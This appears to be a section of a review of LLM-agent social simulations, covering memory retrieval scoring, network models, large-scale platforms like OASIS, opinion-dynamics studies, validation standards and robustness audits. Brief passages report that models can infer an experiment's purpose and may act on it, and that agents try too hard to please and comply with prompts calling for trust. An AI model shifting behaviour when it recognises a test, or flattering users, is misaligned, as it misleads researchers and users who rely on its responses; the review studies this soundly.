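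The effect of memory design varies between studies. Chuang and colleagues found that some groups became more divided when agents had a summarised memory instead of a full history, while Downes and colleagues rebuilt the naming game and found that changing the memory format made no detectable difference. Ye and colleagues showed agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the same history as a table or as sentences, with or without running totals. Cooperation changed by at most 6.2 percentage points for GPT-5.2, 2.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 1.0 for DeepSeek V3.2. It changed by up to 13.8 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but that model's runs varied so much that the difference was not significant. By comparison, changing the layout of the persona had shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points. All four versions of the history contained the same facts, so the study tested how a program presents a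 memory, not how much it keeps.

Simulations that run for days produce more events than a prompt can usefully hold. Park and colleagues found that summarising everything made agents vague. They asked Isabella, the agent who hosted the Valentine's Day party in Smallville, what she was passionate about. Given a summary of all her experiences, she talked about collaborating on events and keeping the café clean. When the program instead searched her log for relevant entries, she talked about making people feel welcome.

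The search gives every entry a score:

score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

- Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of simulated hours since the program last retrieved the memory. It halves about every 138 hours, or nearly six days.
- Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the event happens. Cleaning a room got 2, and asking a crush out on a date got 8.
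- Relevance is the similarity in meaning between the memory and the current situation. The program converts both texts into lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them, which is close to 1 for texts about the same thing.

The program rescales each component so that the lowest value in the log becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three components, each with a weight of 1. The top-ranked memories that fit go into the prompt.

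Suppose a neighbour asks an agent what she thinks of Sam, who is running for mayor, and the agent's log has three entries. Each cell shows the raw value followed by the rescaled value.

| Memory | Last retrieved | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam said he was running for mayor | 48 hours ago | 0.786 → 0.67 | 6 → 0.63 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.29 |
| She broke up with her partner | 200 hours ago | 0.367 → 0 | 9 → 1 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 1.14 |
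| She ate breakfast alone | 1 hour ago | 0.995 → 1 | 1 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.00 |

The conversation with Sam ranks first, whereas a window holding only the latest event would have kept the breakfast. Rescaling makes each score depend on the rest of the log. If the three memories were one, two and three hours old, their raw recency values would differ by only 0.01, but the rescaled values would still be 1, 0.5 and 0. Retrieving a memory also resets its recency, so it is more likely to be retrieved again.

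Smallville's log also contained reflections, which are conclusions that the model draws from an agent's memories. The program requested them whenever the importance scores of recent events totalled more than 150, which happened about two or three times a day. Without reflections, an agent named Klaus wanted to spend an hour with the neighbour he ran into most often, but with them he chose Maria, who shared his enthusiasm for research.

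*Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), a survey of memory systems for agents, reports that most systems that retrieve memories still use this score. Later variants mainly refine the relevance part. *GATSim* (2025), a simulator of travel within a city, matches memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time.

### Who is linked to whom

Apart from pairs and whole groups in which everybody reads everybody, simulations mostly use five kinds of network.

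| Network | How the program links agents | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Every pair has the same chance of a link | No particular society; a baseline for comparison |
| Lattice | Agents sit on a grid and link to the nearest ones | Contact limited by distance, as between neighbouring farms |
| Small-world | Tight clusters, plus a few long-distance links | Circles of friends with some acquaintances elsewhere |
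| Scale-free | Newcomers prefer agents that already have many links | Platforms where a few accounts have huge followings |
| Homophilous | Agents link mostly to others like themselves | Friendships among people of similar background or opinion |

One network can have several of these properties. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, used an existing rule that builds scale-free networks with adjustable homophily. Agents join one at a time, and newcomer j links to existing agent i with probability

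h_ij · k_i / Σ_l (h_lj · k_l)

Here k_i is the number of links agent i already has. The preference h_ij equals h if the two agents belong to the same group and 1 − h if they don't. For example, a newcomer might choose between an opponent with ten links and an ally with four. At h = 0.5, group membership has no effect and the newcomer picks the opponent 71% of the time. At h = 0.75, the weights are 2.5 for the opponent and 3 for the ally, so the newcomer picks the ally 55% of the time. At h = 1 the newcomer links only to allies, and at h = 0 only to opponents. In Bück-Kaeffer and colleagues' runs, built-in homophily affected agreement between linked agents more than the choice between a random and a scale-free network did.

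Some simulations add a ranked feed. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, imitated those of two platforms. Their version of Reddit ranks a post with more upvotes than downvotes by

log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (time of posting in seconds) / 45,000

A post needs ten times the net votes to rank level with one that appeared 12.5 hours (45,000 seconds) later. The simulated version of X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts from followed accounts by likes. For posts from other accounts, it multiplies a freshness score, a score for the author's follower count, and the similarity between the post and the reader's profile and recent posts. An author with a million followers gets twice the follower score of one with fewer than a thousand.

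Letting agents choose their own links reflects how people choose their company, but it makes results harder to interpret. If linked agents agree at the end of a simulation, they may have persuaded one another, or they may have formed links with agents who already agreed with them. Researchers can separate these explanations by holding either the opinions or the links fixed.

### Who replies to whom

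Ye and colleagues fixed both in their echo-chamber experiment of October 2026. They placed 100 agents on a network with an average of eight links each and a few very well-connected members. Each agent had a fixed opinion, from −2 to +2, on whether governments should regulate advanced AI more strictly. In each of 15 rounds, randomly selected agents read recent posts by their neighbours and then posted, reposted, replied or stayed silent. Only the pattern of reposts and replies could vary.

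To measure how far like-minded agents interacted, the study used assortativity:

r = (share of interactions within groups − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If 100 replies include 40 among supporters of regulation, 40 among opponents and 10 in each direction between them, the share within groups is 80%. Each side sends and receives half of the replies, so chance would produce 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. This gives r = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If supporters instead send and receive 90% of all replies, chance would put 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of replies within groups, so an observed share of 82% gives r = 0. A high raw share can therefore occur without an echo chamber, merely because one side is larger or more active.

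The table shows how much r changed by the last round when the researchers altered one setting, averaged over 30 runs per condition.

| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of acting in a round, from 0.3 to 0.5 | +0.068 | +0.103 | +0.108 | +0.107 |
| Memory, from two rounds to four | −0.009 | +0.063 | +0.080 | +0.092 |
| Feed, from up to five posts to up to ten | +0.001 | +0.010 | +0.015 | +0.008 |
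| Persona in prose instead of a list | −0.194 | −0.002 | −0.035 | −0.023 |

More active agents interacted more with their own side in all four models, and a longer memory had the same effect in three. Feed size made a small but significant difference only for Gemini.

These results may have a common explanation, which Ye and colleagues did not test. The prompt contains no record of the past except the feed, so the memory setting probably controls how many rounds back the feed reaches. An agent with eight neighbours, each acting 30% of the time, has about five posts available from the last two rounds. A feed limit of five already shows nearly all of them, so raising it to ten adds almost nothing. More active neighbours or a feed that reached further back would give the agent more posts from its own side to choose from. GPT-5.2's insensitivity to the memory setting does not fit this explanation.

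For GPT-5.2, rewriting the persona as prose changed r more than any of these settings. After the rewrite, the agents chose the same type of action in 99.7% of decisions, but the share of their replies and reposts directed at the other side rose by 5.15 percentage points. For DeepSeek, rewriting the persona raised the share of interactions within groups by 7 percentage points but did not change r significantly.

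The structure also depended on how much homophily the researchers built into the network and on which side held the best-connected positions. Ye and colleagues claim that the agents formed something like an echo chamber, but they call this inconclusive because they had not set a threshold for what would count as one.

### Homophily and unequal groups

In Cau and colleagues' study, agents could change their opinions but not their links. The opinions concerned the ship of Theseus, a puzzle about whether a ship is still the same ship after its crew has replaced every part. Of the 100 agents, 50%, 30% or 10% started out strongly agreeing that it is, and the rest strongly disagreeing. Homophily ran from h = 0 to h = 1 in five steps.

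In each of 100 rounds, every agent heard an argument from a random neighbour and accepted, rejected or ignored it. Accepting moved the agent one point towards the neighbour on a seven-point scale, and rejecting moved it one point away. The researchers ran each combination ten times with Llama 3.2 3B and ten times with Gemma 3 4B.

With equal groups and low homophily, Llama agents left the extremes within about 20 rounds and mostly settled on agreement or mild agreement. Higher homophily slowed the shift. Gemma agents hardly moved, whatever the homophily or group sizes. The update rule may hide some of the Gemma agents' behaviour, because an agent already at the end of the scale can't move further when it rejects an opposing argument, so rejecting the argument looks the same as ignoring it.

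In Llama, groups of unequal size had the most surprising effect. At h = 0, the population moved towards agreement even when only ten of the 100 agents had started out agreeing. This may be partly because each of the other 90 was linked only to members of that minority. When h was between 0.25 and 0.75, opinions stayed mostly on the majority's side.

Cau and colleagues then told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours. Gemma agents now changed their minds if homophily was low. With a minority of ten, the change was substantial only at h = 0, where agents in the majority would have learned that all their neighbours disagreed with them. This resembles the conformity experiments, in which models gave way to a unanimous group.

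Two features of the design make the detailed results less reliable. Under the published rules, agents with identical opinions can't influence each other, so no agent should have changed its opinion at h = 1, where all links stay within a group. Llama agents did change theirs, which suggests that some links connected different groups or that the program differed from its description. The prompt also let agents choose to "IGNORE" their own original opinion, but the program treated this answer as ignoring the neighbour's argument. The study used only one network for each level of homophily, so it can't show how much the results depend on that particular network.

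### Agents that never change their minds

Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026), in *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, studied a minority that influences everyone directly. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents read one another's opinions and reasons for ten rounds. Up to ten were biased, meaning they always held the most favourable opinion, +2. The rest started at −1, 0 or 1 and could move by at most one point per round. The table shows these neutral agents' average movement over 15 runs beside the results of two formulas.

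| | No biased agents | 2 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulating AI for safety | 0.02 | 0.25 | 1.20 | 1.49 |
| Vaccine mandates | 0.66 | 1.01 | 1.60 | 1.89 |
| Stricter immigration policy | 0.78 | 1.15 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Aggressive climate action | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.51 | 1.92 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen formula | −0.05 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Plain averaging (DeGroot) | 0 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 1.80 |

Berjawi and colleagues compared the agents only with the Friedkin–Johnsen formula and concluded that interaction through language amplifies a minority's influence. But in their version of the formula, neutral agents permanently give half the weight to their first opinion, whereas the prompt showed the Llama agents only their latest one. The last row uses the DeGroot formula, which gives first opinions no such lasting weight. With ten biased agents, it gives a shift of 1.80, within the range of the four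 topics. Most of the supposed amplification may therefore just reflect the fact that the Llama agents were not tied to their first opinions.

On three of the four topics, the neutral agents also drifted towards support without any biased agents. The biased agents pushed in the same direction, so the experiment can't show whether a minority pushing against the model's own tendency would be as effective. Berjawi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

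They also report that the neutral agents' wording came to resemble that of the biased agents, even where opinions moved only moderately. Someone reading the messages might therefore overestimate how much the agents agree. However, the paper also gives a similarity value for groups with no biased agents, where its formula has nobody to compare the neutral agents with.

### A million agents

Cau and colleagues stopped at 100 agents to save computing power. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a general trade-off among computing power, running time, the number of agents and the accuracy of each agent. OASIS is the clearest example of what a designer gives up to simulate a large number of agents.

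An OASIS agent's memory holds the posts it has seen, with their likes and comments, and its own past actions with the reasons for them. Agents can follow, unfollow and mute one another. For the largest runs, Yang and colleagues started from 196 real users with large followings and had a language model invent the rest. Each invented user had two interests and a fixed probability of following each real user who shared them. This probability is 0.2 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix.

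The run with a million invented users simulated three hours in 60 steps of three minutes each, and took up to a week on 24 graphics processors. An ordinary agent had a 1% chance of acting at each step, so the chance that it never acted was 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, and only about 12% acted more than once. Most of the million therefore never used their memory of earlier actions. The activity rate affects results. When Yang and colleagues made every agent act at every step in a smaller test, the simulation no longer reproduced the spread of real posts well. Ye and colleagues' experiment also suggests that activity matters.

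Yang and colleagues argue that size makes group behaviour more realistic, but their evidence for this is thin:

- The same 196 core agents gave more varied advice on a dilemma when the population grew to 10,196, and more helpful advice again at 100,196. Another language model judged helpfulness, using criteria meant for AI assistants, such as politeness. Good advice is not the same as human-like advice.
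- Agents commented on false statements such as "Shanghai is a twin city of Atlanta", some of which started with a like or a dislike. With 100 agents, the first vote made no difference. With 10,000, comments on disliked statements disagreed more strongly with them. But the larger run also had 100 times as many statements and about 100 times as many comments, so it could detect an effect that the small run would have missed.

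The comparisons with people come from much smaller simulations. Yang and colleagues replayed 198 real Twitter cascades, each with 100 to 700 users. The typical error was about 30%, and the simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. In another test, 3,600 agents voted on real Reddit comments. When a comment started with a like, the agents' votes resembled those of people in an earlier experiment. When it started with a dislike, the agents followed it, while people tended to correct it with upvotes.

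The million-agent run has no human counterpart. False news stories in that run led to more related posts than true ones on all four topics, whereas false posts in MOSAIC drew little engagement. Yang and colleagues counted a post as related to a story if the two shared enough distinctive words, so a post debunking the story could also count.

Other projects reduce the computation needed for the agents themselves. AgentTorch, which Yang and colleagues list for comparison, simulates 8.4 million people by querying a model once for each type of person, grouped for example by age and gender. *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) simulates a billion.

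*AgentSociety* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) simulated fewer agents in more depth. It generated the daily lives of more than 10,000 agents, with 5 million interactions among the agents and between them and their surroundings. That is about 500 interactions per agent, whereas OASIS's million agents wrote 733,824 posts, fewer than one each. AgentSociety's agents have emotions and needs, according to its documentation, while an OASIS agent's memory is limited to posts and actions. AgentSociety's agents also live in a simulated environment, so they can react to more than one another's messages. An agent with 500 experiences needs a way to choose among them, so the design of its memory matters far more than it did for an OASIS user who acted once.

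## When a simulation says something about people

A simulation's result is, to begin with, a result about agents. Studies that use it to draw conclusions about people rely on an argument that few of them spell out:

1. An agent on its own responds as a person would in the same situation.
2. Agents that interact go on responding as interacting people would.
3. Therefore, what happened in the group of agents would also happen in a group of people.

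Suppose that 100 agents play the parents at a school. They hear a rumour about a vaccine, and after ten rounds of discussion 60 of them want to refuse it. That figure is a forecast about real parents only if two premises hold. The first is that each agent reacts to the rumour as the kind of parent it plays would. The second is that the agents still react like parents in round ten, after reading one another's worried messages.

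### Evidence for each premise

To support the first premise, researchers need to compare how people and agents answer the same question, including the average answer, how much the answers vary and how they change when the situation changes. The best evidence comes from studies without any interaction. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average effects across 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans, after a correction for measurement error. It also describes 1,052 agents, each with the transcript of a long interview with a real person in its prompt. These agents predicted the people's survey answers 85% as well as the people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. If people repeat 80% of their answers, such an agent gets about 68% right. Most simulated societies give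 their agents only a few lines of persona, so these results don't show that they are equally accurate.

The second premise needs evidence from agents in contact with one another. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) calls the step from single agents to groups the "micro-to-macro validity gap". Good individual answers do not close this gap. If 100 agents run on the same model and all lean slightly towards agreeing, their errors point the same way, and every agent then reads messages that contain them. Among 100 people who each misjudge something in their own way, many of the errors would cancel out.

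In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents behave in conversation as their own survey answers predict. They asked each agent privately how much it favoured something, such as remote work, and how open it was to persuasion. They then paired agents for a discussion, and another language model scored each pair's final agreement from 1 to 5. With Gemma 3 12B, the broad pattern looked human. Average agreement fell from 3.76 between agents with identical preferences to 1.90 between agents with opposite ones. Oddly, though, two agents that both strongly favoured something scored 4.8, while two that both strongly disliked it scored only 2.6. It was also odd that telling both agents to hold a firm stance raised agreement by 0.20, even when they started from opposite ends.

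Mooney and colleagues ran four such closer checks on nine open models with up to 12 billion parameters, and no more than one model passed any of them. The expected patterns come from theories of human behaviour, without a matching human experiment, and the model that scored agreement may have scored two agents' shared complaints as disagreement. The test still shows how agents can pass a survey and then behave in a discussion in ways the survey does not predict.

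A group result can also match people when the first premise is false. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' agents cooperated at roughly the human average although they were too alike and reacted wrongly to their neighbours. A direct comparison of groups is therefore evidence in its own right, but only for the conditions compared. Researchers usually build a simulation to learn about new situations, and without the premises nothing justifies extending the match to them.

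### Four grades of evidence

The weakest evidence that a simulation reflects human behaviour is that it looks believable. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 studies in which interacting language-model agents were meant to reproduce human social behaviour. Subjective assessments were the main form of validation in 22 of them and the only form in 15. The judges were the researchers, paid raters or another language model, and Larooij and Törnberg object that using a language model as the judge is circular. Human judges are not much more reliable, because untrained readers struggle to tell AI text from human text even where a computer analysis finds large differences. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* adds that many studies show only a few selected transcripts, which hides how much the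 runs differ.

A match with a group average is better evidence, but different populations can share an average. Suppose 30% of users share a false story. In one population, everybody has a 30% chance of sharing it, and a warning label halves that chance. In another, 30% of users share everything and ignore labels. The label cuts sharing to 15% in the first population and does nothing in the second, so a simulation with the right average could still be wrong about the label's effect. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) warns that agents with too little variety may reproduce a biased average and neglect marginalised groups.

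Matching individuals is harder, as Pohl and colleagues found for changes of opinion using matched participants. In *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) asked models with 8 billion parameters to predict a real user's next reply to a post or news article. They gave the models up to 29 of the user's earlier replies, a biography that another model had written from those replies, or both. Earlier replies worked better than biographies, which is a concern for the many simulations that describe their agents in a paragraph.

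The predictions were still poor. The best model scored 0.053 in English on a 0-to-1 scale of word overlap, and 0.083 after fine-tuning on other users' replies. When one user complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real reply was a laughing "Story of my life". The fine-tuned model replied that the user should be grateful to have a job. Nobody could predict exact replies well, because much of what prompts them is unavailable to the model.

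The Luxembourgish results also show that simulated replies can become more believable while becoming less accurate. Before fine-tuning, replies from Ministral, one of the three models, were about three times as long as the real ones. Fine-tuning brought them close to the right length but moved their meaning slightly further from what the users had written.

The strongest evidence that a simulation reflects human behaviour is a correct prediction of how an intervention affects people, when the researchers did not use that result to build the simulation. This tests the response to a change, which forecasts depend on. GPT-4's predictions of 70 experiments come close to this standard for people answering alone. For interacting agents, one of the nearest attempts is Yang and colleagues' test with Reddit comments, in which the agents matched people's reaction to an early like but not to an early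 dislike.

The validation a simulation needs depends on its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg call a model operationally valid if it is accurate enough for its intended use. A simulation of how a feed algorithm changes what people share needs its sharing behaviour checked. Human-sounding posts are weak evidence that this behaviour is realistic, yet many studies validate the style of the text and then draw conclusions about the dynamics.

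### Validation and robustness

Validation compares a simulation with people, while robustness is whether its result holds under reasonable changes in how the simulation is built. A result can pass one test and fail the other. People give less over time, but Teo's Qwen 2.5 models did not at any of the six sizes, so that result is robust to model size but wrong about people. Llama 4 Scout roughly matched the human cooperation rate in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' game, but the match did not hold when the model changed.

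Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested robustness on a task where a formula gives the correct next opinion for every agent. They used a version of the bounded confidence model in which each agent moves to the average opinion of all neighbours whose opinions fall within its threshold. Twenty Llama 2 agents read their neighbours' posts about free markets and planned economies, and each wrote an updated opinion. A final prompt turned that text into a number, and the researchers counted how often the number fell on the wrong side of the debate.

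They then asked for the number in slightly different ways:

| How the prompt asked for the number | Wrong side, everyone linked | Wrong side, average of four networks |
|---|---|---|
| Side first, then strength | 11.8% | 13% |
| The same, with the question about the side reworded | 44.0% | 28% |
| One score from −5 to +5 | 49.3% | 53% |

The paper's headline figure, 44.0%, is the largest of the four for the rewording, which had less effect in the sparser networks. Results also varied a lot between runs. Another test removed line breaks and apostrophes from all the prompts without changing their meaning. This brought Llama 3 agents closer to the formula, cutting their average error from 2.1 to 1.2 points.

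The changes in the table affected only the prompt that reads off the opinion, so the agents may have written much the same things each time. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the measurement was unreliable than that the agents were unstable. Unreliable measurement is still a problem for a study that reports such numbers as its result or feeds them into the next round. The models are old, and matching a formula doesn't show that a simulation matches people. But comparison with the formula reveals errors that would otherwise be mistaken for social behaviour.

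Most of the 35 studies in Larooij and Törnberg's review relied on a single run, partly because of cost. They estimate that a run in which 100 agents each interact 10 times in each of 100 steps takes 100,000 calls to the model, which cost about $5 with the cheapest OpenAI model in June 2025 and $100 with GPT-4.1. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten runs per combination, takes 1,000 runs and would cost $5,000 or $100,000, although the paper mistakenly gives the second figure as half a million.

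### Six requirements and 576 studies

*The PIMMUR Principles* turns such concerns into six requirements, whose initials form its name. The audited studies appeared between December 2022 and May 2026. The percentages are the shares of studies that met each requirement, among those that reported enough to judge:

- Profile (85%): agents differ in background, values or ways of thinking.
- Interaction (93%): agents react to what others do, instead of reading a summary such as "10 others chose A".
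- Memory (84%): agents keep and update what they have learned.
- Minimal control (47%): the prompt does not tell agents to show the behaviour under study.
- Unawareness (38%): the model can't tell what the experiment is testing.
- Realism (36%): the benchmark is data about people, not an idealised mathematical model.

Only 14 studies (2.4%) met all six, and 91.1% clearly failed at least one. The three weakest requirements vary by phenomenon:

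| Phenomenon | Studies | Minimal control | Unawareness | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity and peer influence | 34 | 59% | 16% | 18% |
| Opinion change | 57 | 53% | 31% | 38% |
| Polarization and echo chambers | 35 | 46% | 46% | 58% |
| Information diffusion and misinformation | 31 | 35% | 31% | 69% |
| Cooperation, reciprocity and trust | 29 | 54% | 29% | 36% |
| Public goods and shared resources | 28 | 58% | 11% | 30% |

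A result can still be true if the study fails a requirement, so the audit also reran five published experiments under the stricter conditions. The effects that vanished or reversed included the decay of messages in the "telephone game" and the tendency of friendships and enmities to settle into balanced patterns, as when a friend's friend becomes a friend.

The reruns show that the original effects depended on how the researchers had built the simulations, but not that the stricter versions are more like people. Human memory does compress and reinterpret a message as it passes from person to person. If agents stop losing details once nobody instructs them to paraphrase, the original simulation matched human behaviour because of that instruction, and the stricter one no longer matches it.

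### Three ways to get the expected result for the wrong reason

A model may reproduce a finding because its training data describe it. Larooij and Törnberg consider this a serious risk when researchers validate a simulation against well-known social patterns, which the training data very likely include. The dispute over the naming game was about the same problem. To check for it, researchers can compare the simulation with human results that were unpublished when the model's training ended. They can also change the rules so that the well-known outcome would be wrong. If a game's new payoffs make cooperation the selfish choice and the agents still defect at the usual rate, they are probably repeating the literature.

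An agent can also recognise an experiment without recalling its results. If asked to divide ten dollars with a stranger, it may infer that the researcher is measuring generosity and give more than it otherwise would. People do the same. The psychologist Martin Orne reported in 1959 that an effect appeared only in participants who could state the experimenter's hypothesis.

To measure the risk, *The PIMMUR Principles* gave the instructions from each study to six recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3, and asked them to infer what the simulation was for. They were right in 65.2% of cases, compared with 50.8% for older models in a pilot on 39 papers. The paper concludes that more capable models are less suitable as stand-ins for people, but part of the rise may come from the different sample of studies. A model that can name the purpose when asked also may not act on it in a game,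 where it only has to choose a move. The test identifies simulations at risk, but to find out whether recognition matters, a researcher could run the same game in its textbook wording and in disguise and compare the agents' choices.

Writing the expected result into the prompt is the most direct way to get it. According to the audit, about half of the prompts imposed constraints that determined the outcome in advance. Whether an instruction does this depends on the research question. Making most agents very selfish would bias a study of how people in general play a public goods game, but it suits a study of how selfish people play one. The simplest check is to delete the instruction and run the simulation again, as Chuang and colleagues did when they compared discussions with and without prompted confirmation bias.

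### The case for the method

Anthis and colleagues accept most of these criticisms but argue that researchers can overcome them. They describe five problems: simulated people are too alike, misrepresent particular groups, try too hard to please, can give humanlike answers through non-human processes, and may fail in situations unlike those researchers have already studied.

Their example of too little variety is a game in which two players each name a number from 11 to 20 and receive that many points, plus 20 more for naming exactly one less than the other player. Someone who expects the other to say 20 should say 19, someone who expects 19 should say 18, and so on. People's choices varied widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always said 19 or 20.

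Some of these problems come from choices that make models better assistants. A model trained to avoid stereotypes may assume that half of all chief executives are women, although about 90% of those in the Fortune 500 were men in 2024. This makes it worse at simulating a business. A tendency to please users may also explain why, in Xie and colleagues' games, GPT-4 trusted strangers more than people do and complied when the prompt called for trust.

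Anthis and colleagues recommend using long interviews instead of demographic labels, fine-tuning on social science data, and asking a model to predict what a person would do, as an expert might, instead of playing that person. They point out that most studies have tried few of these methods, so poor results so far are weak evidence about what is possible. This is a fair reply to anyone who calls the method hopeless. But their strongest evidence concerns people answering alone, and it barely addresses the second premise of the argument.

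They also expect progress in language models to help, while *The PIMMUR Principles* predicts that it will hurt because better models recognise more experiments. The evidence is mixed. Larger models in the same family usually made smaller errors in Pohl and colleagues' test, but newer models did not reliably behave more like people in Yan and colleagues' study of trust.

Researchers agree more about what the method can do now. Anthis and colleagues recommend it for pilot and exploratory studies, where finding an interesting possibility matters more than avoiding a false one. Larooij and Törnberg, who are much more sceptical, also see a use in early theorising and in trying out ideas quickly. If a simulation produces 20 hypotheses and four turn out to be true of people, it has been useful, provided that somebody tests all 20.

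Researchers can also use agents to rehearse a study, which takes little realism. A rehearsal can reveal, before any participant is paid, that a question is ambiguous, that everybody picks the same option or that the analysis code fails. But agents are a poor guide to how many participants to recruit. On the fixed lattice in Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues' experiment, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation only about 40% as large among agents as among people. The sample needed to detect a given difference grows with the square of the standard deviation, so a researcher who planned from the agents would recruit about a sixth of the people required.

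### Matching the claim to the tests

For simulations that fall between a rehearsal and a forecast, Ye and colleagues propose that a claim should be no stronger than the tests behind it. Their scheme, TRAILS (Taxonomy for Robustness Audits In LLM Simulations), distinguishes three kinds of claim. Exploratory claims, about what might happen, need only modest checks that the result does not come from a single prompt, model or random draw. Mechanism claims, about why something happens, need tests of the agents, their memory, their interaction, the environment and the measurements. Policy claims, about what an intervention would do, need the most testing. All three need more testing if the simulation is open-ended or the subject is high-stakes, such as public health.

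Representation tests give the model the same information in a different form, such as a persona with a new layout. Design tests change the simulated system itself, for example its network, group size or underlying model. Before running the tests, researchers state the claim, decide how much of the effect must survive, and say which changes correspond to real differences between social situations. Afterwards they classify the claim as robust, scope-limited, implementation-sensitive or inconclusive. Ye and colleagues' own finding that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate is implementation-sensitive, because a new persona layout cut cooperation by 75 points.

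An invented study shows how the scheme works. A hundred agents running on one model debate a charge for driving into the city centre, on a network where a few accounts have most of the followers. They see each post's like count in only half of the runs. The variance of their final opinions is 1.2 with like counts and 0.9 without, a fall of 0.3. The researchers want to write that platforms can reduce polarization by hiding like counts, which is a policy claim. They decide in advance that the fall must still be at least 0.1 after each change to the simulation, and run every version 30 times with like counts and 30 times without.

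| Change to the simulation | Counterpart among people? | Fall in variance when like counts are hidden |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.30 |
| Personas as lists instead of prose | No | 0.27 |
| Like counts in words instead of digits | No | 0.24 |
| Random network without large accounts | Yes | 0.04 |
| Second model | No | 0.21 |
| Third model | No | −0.02 |

The effect survives both changes of presentation. It disappears in the random network, so the claim is limited to networks where a few accounts dominate. That limit could apply to human platforms too. The effect also disappears with the third model. The choice of model has no counterpart in people, so this makes the claim implementation-sensitive. The researchers can still make the exploratory claim that hiding like counts might reduce polarization on platforms with very large accounts and deserves a trial. To make a mechanism claim, such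 as that agents copy popular posts, they would have to explain why the effect disappears with the third model and test the copying directly, perhaps by showing agents invented like counts. The whole audit takes 360 runs, which would cost between $1,800 and $36,000 at Larooij and Törnberg's prices.

Ye and colleagues anticipate the objection that full audits are too expensive for small laboratories. They reply that researchers need not test everything and should start with the choices most likely to produce the claimed effect by accident. But an audit is itself a set of simulations and can give unstable answers. In their position paper, doubling the length of the feed strengthened GPT-5.2 agents' preference for their own side by 0.030 on the assortativity scale, while making agents more active had no significant effect. In their October paper, activity had a clear effect and feed length had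 almost none.

Even a perfect audit would not justify the policy claim, as Ye and colleagues acknowledge, because a match with human behaviour needs its own evidence. If all three models in the invented study had agreed, they might still have shared an error, as the six models in Pohl and colleagues' test did by all overusing the neutral position. The researchers would do better to find a platform about to hide its like counts, publish the simulation's forecast before the change, and compare it with what users do afterwards.
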